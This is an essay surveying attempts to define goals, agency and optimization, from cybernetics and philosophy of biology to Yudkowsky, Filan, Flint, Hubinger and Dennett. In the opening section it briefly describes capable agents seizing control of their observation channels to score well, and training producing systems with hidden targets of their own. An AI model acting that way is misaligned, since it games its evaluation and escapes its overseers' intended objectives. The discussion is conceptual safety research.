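# Whether goals, agency and optimization can be given crisp definitions

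## The question, the terms, and why anyone wants a definition

Goals, agency and optimization are everyday ideas that have become technical ones in the study of artificial intelligence. Goal-directedness, which may come in degrees, is the tendency to behave in ways that bring about some outcome across varying circumstances. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, though accounts differ on what else an agent needs. Optimization is a process that pushes the world, or a search through possible designs, towards a small set of states that rank high by some standard. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use all three ideas because they fear a machine that pursues the wrong goal very effectively. They disagree about whether anyone can define these ideas exactly, and about whether the safety of such machines depends on exact definitions.

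We can say that a wall thermostat set to 20 degrees wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and that it turns on the heating because the room is too cold. We can also describe it as a switch, in which a strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes a circuit. Both descriptions predict that the boiler will come on when the room cools, and the second leaves out no physical fact. Is "wanting" just a convenient way to speak, or does it pick out something real that thermostats share with cats and chess programs and that stones lack? The answer matters little for thermostats, but it matters more for large language models, which do a great deal of arithmetic and, some would say, also try to please their users.

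### Policies, utility functions and expected utility

Each way of describing the thermostat has a standard mathematical counterpart. The switch corresponds to a *policy*, a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on if the sensor reads below 20 and off otherwise. A more complicated system may need a policy that depends on its whole history. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) describes a textbook model in which each action is a function of all the earlier actions, observations and rewards.

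A *utility function* represents wants by assigning higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Daniel Bernoulli introduced utility in 1738 as an internal measure of value, unlike external measures such as money, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic basis in 1944. Early AI researchers then adopted the associated idea of rationality, and considered a machine more intelligent the better its choices could be expected to serve its aims.

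Because actions have uncertain results, the theory ranks them by *expected utility*, the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a heating controller must warm a house by six o'clock, and a warm house has utility 10 and a cold one 0. If the controller starts the boiler at four, the house will be warm by six with probability 0.9. If it starts at five, the probability is 0.6.

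- Start at four: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Start at five: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

An expected-utility maximizer starts at four. It would make the same choice if the utilities were 30 and 10, giving totals of 28 and 22. With a third possible outcome, however, the spacing between the utilities matters. The controller should prefer a setting that guarantees a lukewarm house to starting at four if lukewarm is worth 9.5 on the original scale, but not if it is worth 7.

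Inferring goals from behaviour is harder than deriving behaviour from goals. The thermostat's policy fits a utility function that values a room at 20 degrees, but on an ordinary evening it fits equally well with one that values a *sensor reading* of 20 degrees. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. This looks like evidence for the sensor goal, but it also fits the room goal if the candle has given the thermostat a false belief about the room's temperature. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein raise a more serious version of the problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They argue that if we score highly capable agents on their observations, the best scorers are likely to be those that seize control of their observation channels, rather than those that change the things in the world that the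 score was supposed to track.

### Why deconfusion might have to come first

Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that turned to the problem of aligning AI with human interests around 2003. MIRI's researchers are the main source of the view that conceptual work must come before the engineering. Put together from their statements, the argument is this:

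1. **Goals.** To align an AI system is to give it the right goals, which it then reliably pursues.
2. **Checking.** Nobody can check whether a system has the right goals without a definition of what it is for a system to have a goal.
3. **Conclusion.** So a theory of agency must come before reliable alignment.

Soares and Fallenstein come close to making the goals premise a definition when they call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". For the checking premise, they argue that a system that only seems to meet this standard is not good enough, because tests don't catch everything. Their example is a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which Bird and Layzell described in 2002. Given the task of producing an oscillator, it arrived at a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified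 signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Systems much cleverer than a genetic algorithm could produce much worse surprises.

Besides tests, they want to understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks. No computer can build the whole tree, but the idea of it lets a programmer explain why a shortcut ought to work. The analogy supports the value of idealized theory well. It gives weaker support to the checking premise, because chess came with an exact definition of winning,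 and it is disputed whether "having a goal" can be defined in a similar way.

In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares calls the kind of progress MIRI is after *deconfusion*, which he explains as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he was puzzled about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the clearer concepts that mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out. Soares thinks "optimization" and "aiming" still need this kind of clarification, and he offers his own inability to explain them carefully as evidence. He also doubts that the confusion will hinder people from building powerful systems. Evolution had no model of what it was doing, yet it produced brains, which then pursued things like ice cream and birth control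 rather than the spread of genes. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting it step by step to reduce its errors, might likewise yield a capable system with targets of its own.

One of Soares's examples shows why this vagueness matters. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is not a threat to take over the world, even on an implausibly large computer, because it reasons only about a Go board. So some dangers arise only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", but he cannot say what that phrase means. An accurate model of reality can't be the test, because ancient hunters reasoned well about the world without any idea that physical equations describe it.

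Demski and Garrabrant trace part of the trouble to the mathematics of the previous section, which treats the world as a function from actions to outcomes and picks the action with the best outcome. This suits a video game player, who sits outside the game. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world, and made of the same stuff. It has no such function, and the action it will take is one more fact about its environment. They therefore write in *Embedded Agency* that we can't yet say what optimization is, even in theory, "without making major type errors". A type error occurs when a program gives an operation the wrong kind of object.

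*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky that MIRI published, illustrates how much precision would satisfy these researchers. It imagines a civilization that wants to reach the Moon but hasn't yet discovered Newtonian mechanics. Beth, who stands in for MIRI, wants ideas definite enough that one engineer can claim a design would do a certain thing, another can show that it wouldn't, and the first can see that he was wrong. This requires much less than an exact definition of "rocket". She grants that much of a real rocket will never have a compact mathematical description, and she does not expect proofs of a safe landing.

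### The objection from ordinary concepts

Most useful concepts have no exact definition, and people check for them anyway. Doctors decide whether a patient is healthy enough to go home without a definition of health that settles every case, and courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care. So the premise that checking requires an exact definition may be false. A checker needs a test that is reliable in the cases that will come up, and a definition is only one way of getting a test.

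Soares replies that the required precision grows with the forces involved. A doctor meets mostly ordinary patients, but a powerful optimizer may search out precisely the strange cases in which a rough test gives the wrong answer, as with the candle and the thermostat. This seems to be the strongest consideration on MIRI's side, though it shows only that we need more precision for powerful systems, not how much more. Soares is less persuasive when he lists "isn't intelligence an incoherent concept" among the confused remarks that people used to make about AI, because someone can think that intelligence and agency are coherent concepts and still deny that they have exact edges.

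The checking premise is also stronger than some defenders of this research need. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), Issa Rice and David Manheim separate several arguments that the debate had run together. The most modest, incidental utility, is only that work on the theory of agency helps somewhat. The deconfusion argument is that alignment is hopeless while we remain this confused, though the work may end in an imprecise theory or no theory at all. The precise specification argument requires a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up. The prediction argument requires one that would let us roughly predict what an *arbitrary* agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defends the prediction argument, though John Wentworth, an independent advocate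 of similar work, does.

One can believe in deconfusion without expecting it to produce a uniquely correct definition. Rice and Manheim quote Demski as saying "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", and report that he thinks the same about intelligence. He still works on the theory of agents because he remains confused and thinks AI safety is hopeless while the confusion lasts.

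Critics doubt both that exact definitions are possible and that they would be useful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, holds that theories of rationality will always be too imprecise to build on, since each further step of inference adds error, and that an imprecise theory doesn't help enough with alignment. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, expects good reasoning to be messy in its details. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that even an exact theory may not be useful. His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment. AIXI is exactly defined, but no computer can run it, and it seems not to have been applicable to real AI systems.

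The goals premise is open to challenge as well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames alignment as the creation of agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", so a developer might judge a system by its conduct without asking what its real goals are. This helps less than it seems to, because "intention" is no better defined than "goal", and anyone who wants to know how the system will behave in an untested situation will soon have to ask what it is aiming at.

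In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of its own research, and recalled Soares's 2020 judgement that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. These decisions are consistent with the checking premise, since someone who thinks that a theory of agency must come first, and that it will come too late, has good reason to ask for a halt.

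### Four demands in the word "crisp"

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "crisp" in at least four senses. A concept has a *sharp boundary* if every case clearly falls inside or outside it, or falls under it to an exact degree. It has *observer independence* if whether it applies doesn't depend on who describes the system or how they divide it into parts. It has *uniqueness* if independent attempts to formalize it are equivalent, and *predictive exactness* if the quantity it defines supports precise and accurate predictions about real systems.

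Legal adulthood has a sharp boundary. Where the law sets it at 18, everyone is either an adult or a minor, and anyone can tell which from a birth certificate. But the definition isn't unique, since another legislature trying to capture being grown up might choose 21 and have as good a claim. It also lacks predictive exactness, because turning 18 tells us very little about how sensibly someone will behave. The concept of a weed lacks observer independence. One gardener pulls dandelions up as weeds and another grows them to eat, though each can sort the flower bed without hesitation. The middle of a country can be defined exactly but not uniquely. One surveyor might compute the point on which a flat map of the country would balance, and another the point farthest from any border. Both can locate the middle to the metre and still get different places.

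The argument about checking does not depend on all four. An engineer can work out what load a bridge will bear without a rule that separates bridges from large culverts, and one might likewise establish what an AI system will pursue without settling whether thermostats are agents. Predictive exactness matters much more, because the check is meant to show what the system will do in situations that nobody has tried. So does observer independence, because without it one inspector could pass a machine that another fails. Embedded agents are an awkward case here. Demski and Garrabrant note that when the environment contains an exact copy of an agent, whether it controls one body or two depends on how you draw the boundary around it. Uniqueness matters to the extent that rival definitions agree in every test and diverge afterwards, as the room goal and the sensor goal do.

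Four positions recur in the literature, and they differ even over the thermostat. Sharp formalists think that there is an objective fact about whether, and how strongly, a thermostat optimizes, and that mathematics can eventually state it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, sets out this hope in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He is encouraged by the example of computability, a once-informal notion whose formal version is now almost unanimously accepted. On the cluster view, agency is a set of overlapping features, none of which every agent must have, and a thermostat has a few of them. On the stance view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the thermostat wants 20 degrees to the extent that treating it as a rational agent is a good way to predict it. Eliminativists hold that the system under discussion, whether a thermostat or a language model, has no goals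 at all, however natural it is to talk as if it did.

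## Homing torpedoes and bottle caps: defining purpose and optimization

Attempts to define purpose without assuming a mind are older than research on artificial intelligence. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) to this project. The essay, which Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, was one of the founding essays of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The three wanted to say what purposeful animals and machines have in common, using only their inputs and outputs.

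Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with behaviour, which they define as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves only passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the thing stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A roulette wheel has no purpose, and neither does a clock, because its hands have no final position to reach. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have one, and they call it intrinsically purposeful. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they keep the concept because when we lift a glass of water we choose the purpose and not the individual muscle movements. They take this to be a fact of physiology rather than a matter of interpretation.

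The precise part of their account concerns *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls what the thing does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour under this kind of control. Suppose a torpedo points 8 degrees to the left of its target and corrects half of any error it detects. The error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If it instead turns through two and a half times the error, it swings from 8 degrees left to 12 degrees right, then 18 degrees left, and misses. They noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, fail in the same way. Such a patient sits quietly at rest, but when he carries a glass to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Their definition thus led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful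 movement.

### Goals that do not exist, and goals that compete

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the account went wrong from its opening definition. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a static object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. This objection does little damage, because the account requires a purposeful object to supply energy, and a lamp post on a busy street supplies none. More seriously, Taylor argued that it is hard to identify the goal of any inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes. He also raised the problem of goals that don't exist. Explorers may spend years looking for a lost city that nobody ever built. They have a purpose, but they can't receive signals from the city or stand in any relation to it.

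Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. For example, a weapon might persistently hunt down the wrong people, against its maker's intentions. That seems right, and it answers the suggestion that the torpedo's purpose is only the navy's. But they also appear to have accepted a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful, which suggests how much the concept had broadened in seven years.

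Two philosophers of science, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961, relied on a pattern in behaviour instead of signals from the target. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states the pattern as two conditions:

- **Plasticity.** The system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence.** Within some range of disturbances, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

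A falcon satisfies both conditions. Wherever we release it, it heads for prey, and if the prey moves or a tree gets in the way, it changes course. Nagel's example, the system that keeps mammalian blood at about 90 per cent water, also satisfies both. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. Neither condition mentions purposes, beliefs or desires.

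The conditions do assume that the system usually succeeds. In 1959, and again in a 1963 book, Israel Scheffler asked what happens when it doesn't. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out, its crouching is equally compatible with waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. The thermostat has the same problem, since it might be aiming at the temperature of the room or only at the reading on its sensor.

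Defining the cat's goal by what it would do runs into counterexamples. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it. But Scheffler pointed out that if a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone for that, and it wasn't crouching there for cream. Tugby gives a case with the opposite problem, in which the cat is after a mouse but would never have caught one, because its owner would have offered it salmon the moment a mouse emerged. We can add "provided nothing interferes", but then we have to say what counts as interference, and if it is whatever would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the condition is trivial. Tugby compares this with the trouble philosophers have had in defining fragility as what would happen if something were struck. He thinks we should consider treating goal-directedness as a real property of certain systems, which explains facts about what they would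 do but does not consist in them. This may be correct, but it gives up the main attraction of the older programme, that an observer with no prior views about goals could find out whether a system had one.

### A marble in a bowl

Braithwaite and Nagel's conditions also count too many systems as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any direction, after any push that keeps it inside the rim. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble's motion is both plastic and persistent, and that the same is true of a pendulum in the wind and a vast number of other systems that settle into equilibrium.

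Nagel tried to exclude cases like a marble settling in a bowl by requiring that the forces that disturb a system be independent of the forces that restore it, apart from whatever balance the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is detached from the engine, no law of nature ties the spread of its arms to the engine's speed. The marble seems different, because gravity and the shape of the bowl determine both how far a push moves it and how strongly it is pulled back.

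Bedau tests several versions of this requirement. If it asks only for two independent variables, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets it. If it asks for two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood but not to each other. Nagel's test of taking the system apart doesn't distinguish the marble from goal-directed systems, because a marble in a shattered bowl also stops returning to the bottom. Finally, Bedau considers requiring the causal connection to be complicated, and describes an apparatus of coupled pendulums, balloons and magnets, one part of which responds to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, that meets this requirement but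 has no more of a goal than the marble.

In his own view, the marble isn't goal-directed because its behaviour benefits no one. If a marble in a bowl served as a creature's organ of balance, it would behave exactly as it does now but would be part of a goal-directed system. This has some merit as an account of why we talk of purposes in biology, but it fits torpedoes badly. A torpedo left over from a war might still pursue passing ships after everyone who wanted ships sunk has died. It would benefit nobody, but I doubt that a sailor would call it less goal-directed for that reason.

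Another response is that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only relative to someone's interest in it. Bedau objects that there are surely organisms nobody will ever discover that still pursue goals, and that taking an interest in a marble doesn't give it one. Nagel was less certain. In a passage that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, or whether the same system may count as either depending on how we view it. He had in mind that before Newton, people regarded even the fall of a stone and the rise of smoke as goal-directed.

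### Measuring optimization in bits

AI researchers ran into similar difficulties when they tried to define optimization. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure it. List the possible outcomes, rank them by the preferences of the supposed optimizer, and find the share that are at least as good as the one that came about. The amount of optimization is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of that share:

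bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

Ten coins can land in 1,024 ways. If we prefer more heads and find all ten coins showing heads, only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, which gives −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If we find nine heads, 11 outcomes are at least as good (ten with a single tail and one with none), which gives about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

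The measure works for any kind of optimizer and has an exact value once we have chosen probabilities for the outcomes and a ranking of them, but that value depends heavily on both choices. Counting the arrangements equally makes sense for fair coins. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, all ten will land heads with a probability of about 0.35, and the same row of heads scores only 1.5 bits. We can also take any jumble of heads and tails we find, invent a preference that ranks it highest, and give it 10 bits. Yudkowsky's approach therefore needs some limit on the preferences we may attribute, such as a requirement that they give a simpler description of the system than its physics does.

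### The bottle cap, the liver and the Go master

Bits measure how improbable a good outcome is, but we also want to know what caused it. A natural test is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the system had been absent or had acted randomly. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimizers*, Daniel Filan (2018) gives two counterexamples to tests of this type, which he takes to include Yudkowsky's.

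A bottle of water is much more likely to stay full with a cap than with no cap or a cap with a hole in it. Suppose that only 1 in 1,024 uncapped bottles would still be full after a month of evaporation and knocks. A capped bottle that stays full then scores 10 bits, as many as the coins, though the cap is only a rigid object designed to keep water in. Yudkowsky can answer that the cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer, so it fails his requirement. Filan's case doesn't depend on the cap, but he is uneasy about this reply because he thinks something that optimizes badly, in ways we can easily predict from its source code, should surely still count as an optimizer.

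His other example is his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would leave him with a higher bank balance. Yet the liver does not optimize his bank balance, but breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

A reader replied that the cap and the liver both come from real optimizers, a designer and natural selection, so we could call them *downstream* of an optimizer. Filan thought this important, but noted that the proposed test would put his liver downstream of an optimizer of his income. Another reader proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and choose between them based on what it senses so as to raise some score. This rules out the cap, which senses nothing, and the liver as an optimizer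 of Filan's income, since it senses his blood but not his bank balance. The proposal is very close to what the cyberneticists meant, and it leaves a familiar borderline case. Bubbles in boiling water move towards lower pressure, and they count as optimizers only if we say that they could have moved elsewhere.

Years later Filan found an example in which the comparison with absence misclassifies a real optimizer. It borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined people who are responsible for what they do although they could not have done otherwise. In one such case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes Filan as a good Go player who thinks hard about each move and chooses the ones that make him likelier to win.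 The Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him and will take over if Filan starts playing badly or dies. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, so the comparison with absence implies that he is optimizing to lose.

One reply is that his goal is really to win by himself, and that he pursues this very well. But if we can adjust goals this freely, we can say that anything optimizes for exactly what it does, so the person who made this reply added that the goals must be simple. This requirement doesn't handle agents who are mistaken. Suppose a woman in a closed room presses a button because everyone has given her excellent evidence that it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. If we go by results, we would conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. To get her goal right, we must either look inside her to consider what she has reason to believe, or judge her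 by beliefs we choose ourselves.

### Broad basins and internal search

Like Soares, Filan worried that training might produce a system with targets of its own, and he hoped to detect this by examining the program before running it. He therefore wanted a definition that referred to a system's internal workings. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one that avoided his counterexamples.

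*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that generates moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move is an optimizer under this definition. The paper also discusses the bottle cap, which isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm.

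In 2020 Alex Flint also defined optimization by behaviour, but he applied the definition to a whole *optimizing system*, which includes both the thing optimized and whatever does the optimizing. Such a system tends to move into a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it along the way. We can test whether it recovers from disturbances without having to imagine the system gone. The definitions give different results for the cases so far, as follows.

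| System and supposed goal | Negative feedback | Better than if absent | Flint's optimizing system | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo: hitting a ship | Yes | Yes | Yes, while its fuel lasts | No |
| Marble: resting at the bottom of a bowl | No | Hard to apply | Yes, weakly | No |
| Bottle cap: keeping water in | No | Yes | No | No |
| Liver: raising a bank balance | No | Yes | No | No |
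| Human: winning at Go | Yes | Not if Shin is waiting | Yes, against a weak enough opponent | Only while comparing moves |

The bottle cap fails Flint's test because there is no broad basin of states from which the water returns to the bottle. Likewise, if someone empties the bank account, the liver does nothing to refill it, though the liver's owner may well earn the money back. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer about the Go player.

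It does so, though, by describing the whole scene, master included, without saying which part is responsible for the result. We might say that an object optimizes for a result if adding it to a situation turns that situation into an optimizing system. But this brings back the problem with comparing a situation to one where the object is absent, since Filan's side would have been heading for a win without him.

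### How small is a small target?

Flint's definition also depends on the target set being small, and it is not obvious how to measure that. A saucer of water in a dry room ends up dry however much water it starts with, and if we add a spoonful it dries out again. Measured by the volume of liquid, the target is a single value, zero, out of a range of starting values, so evaporation is an optimizing system. But if we count the possible arrangements of the molecules, dispersed water has vastly more than water in a saucer, so the target is much larger than the basin and there has been no optimization.

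Flint's definition can't always count exact physical states, even though these don't depend on our interests, because in classical mechanics an isolated system never funnels a large set of exact states into a smaller one. When the marble comes to rest, its energy has gone into the motion of the molecules in the bowl and the air, and in principle those motions still carry a trace of where it started. The marble's target is small only if we attend to its position and ignore the heat. The same is true of a torpedo, so applying the definition always requires choosing which features to count. The choice need not be arbitrary, and anyone who cares about ships will agree on the features that matter for torpedoes. But it does mean that Flint's definition is not fully independent of the observer. Yudkowsky's measure in bits has the same weakness, because he too needs a way of weighing outcomes.

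However we define smallness, the marble still counts as an optimizing system. Flint accepts this. His optimizing systems closely resemble what mathematicians call attractors, sets of states towards which a system tends from many starting points, and he is willing to treat a ball settling in a valley as a simple case. Nagel thought such a concession would be fatal, because if nearly every process is goal-directed, calling something goal-directed tells us nothing. I don't think this follows. Everything has a weight, and it is still useful to weigh things. If optimization comes in degrees, the marble can have very little of it, since it recovers only from pushes that leave it inside the bowl, whereas a torpedo can chase a ship that turns, and a person can recover from losing a job, moving country or breaking a leg.

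Allowing for degrees doesn't solve every problem, though. Bedau observes that a faulty system will be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong outcome. A thermostat that always settles at 30 degrees is an example, and we would say that it has failed at its goal rather than acquired a different one. Breadth and robustness also don't distinguish kinds of danger very well. Bacteria spread through a population from many starting points, and a warming climate may cause further warming. Those are serious risks, but they call for different remedies from a machine that can enter an unfamiliar situation, work out where it is, and steer accordingly. Learning of this kind seems central to agency, but Flint's definition doesn't include it.

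### Optimizers that don't search

The internal-search definition has the opposite fault. It excludes the marble and the cap, but it also excludes the torpedo. In 2019, Abram Demski distinguished between *selection* and *control*. A selector can examine many candidates and keep the best, as a search algorithm does with moves and natural selection does with organisms. A controller, like a torpedo or a thermostat, has only one attempt and adjusts as it goes. Bits are easy to count for a selector, because we can count the candidates it rejected. For a controller, we have to decide which other outcomes were possible. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer in terms of selection, but a sufficiently good controller might do a great deal of damage without selecting anything.

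Humans are hard to fit under this definition. A driver who brakes for a red light doesn't list possible foot movements and score them, and it is far from clear that anyone has an explicit objective in their head for scoring whole plans. If the definition excludes people for most of the day, that is a problem, especially since Hubinger and colleagues' leading example of one optimizer producing another is evolution producing humans. They can reply that people do sometimes search, as when they plan a journey or choose a move at Go, and that the definition is deliberately narrow. A system that searches can find strategies that nobody saw during training, so it is useful to have a term for such systems. This is a fair defence of a technical term, but it doesn't show that a machine that fails the definition is safe, since a network with enough habits might pursue an unwanted goal quite effectively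 without any search.

There are also optimizers that neither search nor converge. A program asked for the value of x that minimizes (x − 3)² + 1 could try values and keep the best, or start somewhere and step downhill. It could also differentiate the expression, set 2(x − 3) equal to zero, and return 3. This last method examines no candidates and makes no gradual improvement, but it finds the best answer. Mathematicians would call a program that solves optimization problems exactly an optimizer, although one could say that the real optimizing happened earlier, when someone worked out the calculus, much as the bottle cap owes its shape to its designer.

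Rosenblueth and colleagues had met a similar case in 1943. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any report from the frog to correct the movement, so they classed the strike as purposeful but not teleological, which left one of their clearest examples outside their most precise term. Defining optimization as search excludes the braking driver in the same way that requiring feedback excludes the snake. The behavioural tests instead include too much, and marbles, compass needles, bottle caps and livers have all passed one or another of them. I suspect this is because quite different mechanisms can produce the same stable result. A test of results can't distinguish those mechanisms, while a test for one mechanism misses systems that get the same result by another. Filan wanted a test to apply before switching a system on. For that purpose, a few false alarms over marbles would do little harm,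 as long as the test didn't flag everything. Clearing a machine that reaches its target by a route the definition overlooked could do much more.

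## Thermostats and chess computers: agency as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett's account of agency also starts from behaviour, but its test is how well we can predict a system by assuming that it is rational, not whether the system moves in a particular way, such as returning to the same place after a push. Dennett (1971) introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a person who is playing chess against a computer and needs to predict its next move.

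Suppose we offer the chess computer a knight as a trap. If it takes the knight, it will lose a rook three moves later. Dennett describes three ways to predict whether it will take the knight, and calls them stances.

In the *physical stance*, we predict what the computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. We would trace the signals from our typed move through every circuit until the printer struck the paper. This would work in principle even for a damaged computer, but it would be enormously laborious. In practice we take the physical stance towards a computer mostly when something has gone wrong, as when we predict that nothing will happen because it is unplugged.

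From the *design stance*, we ignore what the machine is made of and assume that each part does its job. Suppose the program counts three points for a knight and five for a rook, and looks two moves ahead. Its search finds a gain of three points but ends before the loss of the rook, so it takes the knight. If it looked four moves ahead, it would get 3 − 5 = −2 and leave the knight. Predicting the move this way is much less work than tracing currents, but we need to know the program, and we will be wrong if a component fails. In 1971, Dennett already thought that the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

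From the *intentional stance*, we treat the computer as a rational agent that has information about the position and wants to win. Taking the knight would lose a rook, so we predict that it will leave the knight alone. We can work this out in seconds without knowing anything about circuits or programs. But we can be wrong if the program looks only two moves ahead, if we misjudge what information it has, or if we play chess too badly to see its best move. The stance also often leaves several candidate moves. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

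We can switch between stances without contradicting ourselves. The intentional stance is usually most useful to someone playing against a chess computer, the design stance to a programmer improving it, and the physical stance to an engineer repairing it.

### Useful fiction or real pattern

In 1971 Dennett seemed to hold that the intentional stance was only a tool. He wrote that his definition of intentional systems doesn't say that they really have beliefs and desires, only that we can predict them by ascribing these, and that the decision to do so is pragmatic. This is instrumentalism, the view that we should judge a theory by its usefulness and not ask whether the things it mentions exist. On this reading, "the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" is like "the sun is going down", a convenient way of speaking that doesn't commit us to the thermostat having desires.

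If that is all there is to agency, it is hard to see why anything would not be an agent. In *True Believers*, Dennett considers the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would keep still, as the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance gives us no new predictive power, since we already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit.

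This answer seems to make agency depend on how much the predictor knows. Someone who has never opened a thermostat may find it helpful to think about what it wants, but an engineer gains nothing by doing so. Dennett admits that his earlier presentation sometimes invited this reading, but he rejects it. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He also makes the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in abundance has beliefs in the fullest sense.

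Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses an idea from information theory to explain what kind of fact this is. Take a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Sending it dot by dot takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. If every row repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, we can send that much shorter rule instead. If nine dots break the rule, we can add a list of their positions at about ten bits each, and the message is still far shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots break it at random, even the best code saves less than a fifth. If each dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

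### A chess player made of dots

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to connect patterns of dots with agents. The game runs without players on a grid of square cells, each on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and any other cell goes off or stays off.

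Three cells in a row are on, and every other cell is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells just above and below the middle each have three, so they come on. The row becomes a column, and one step later it is a row again.

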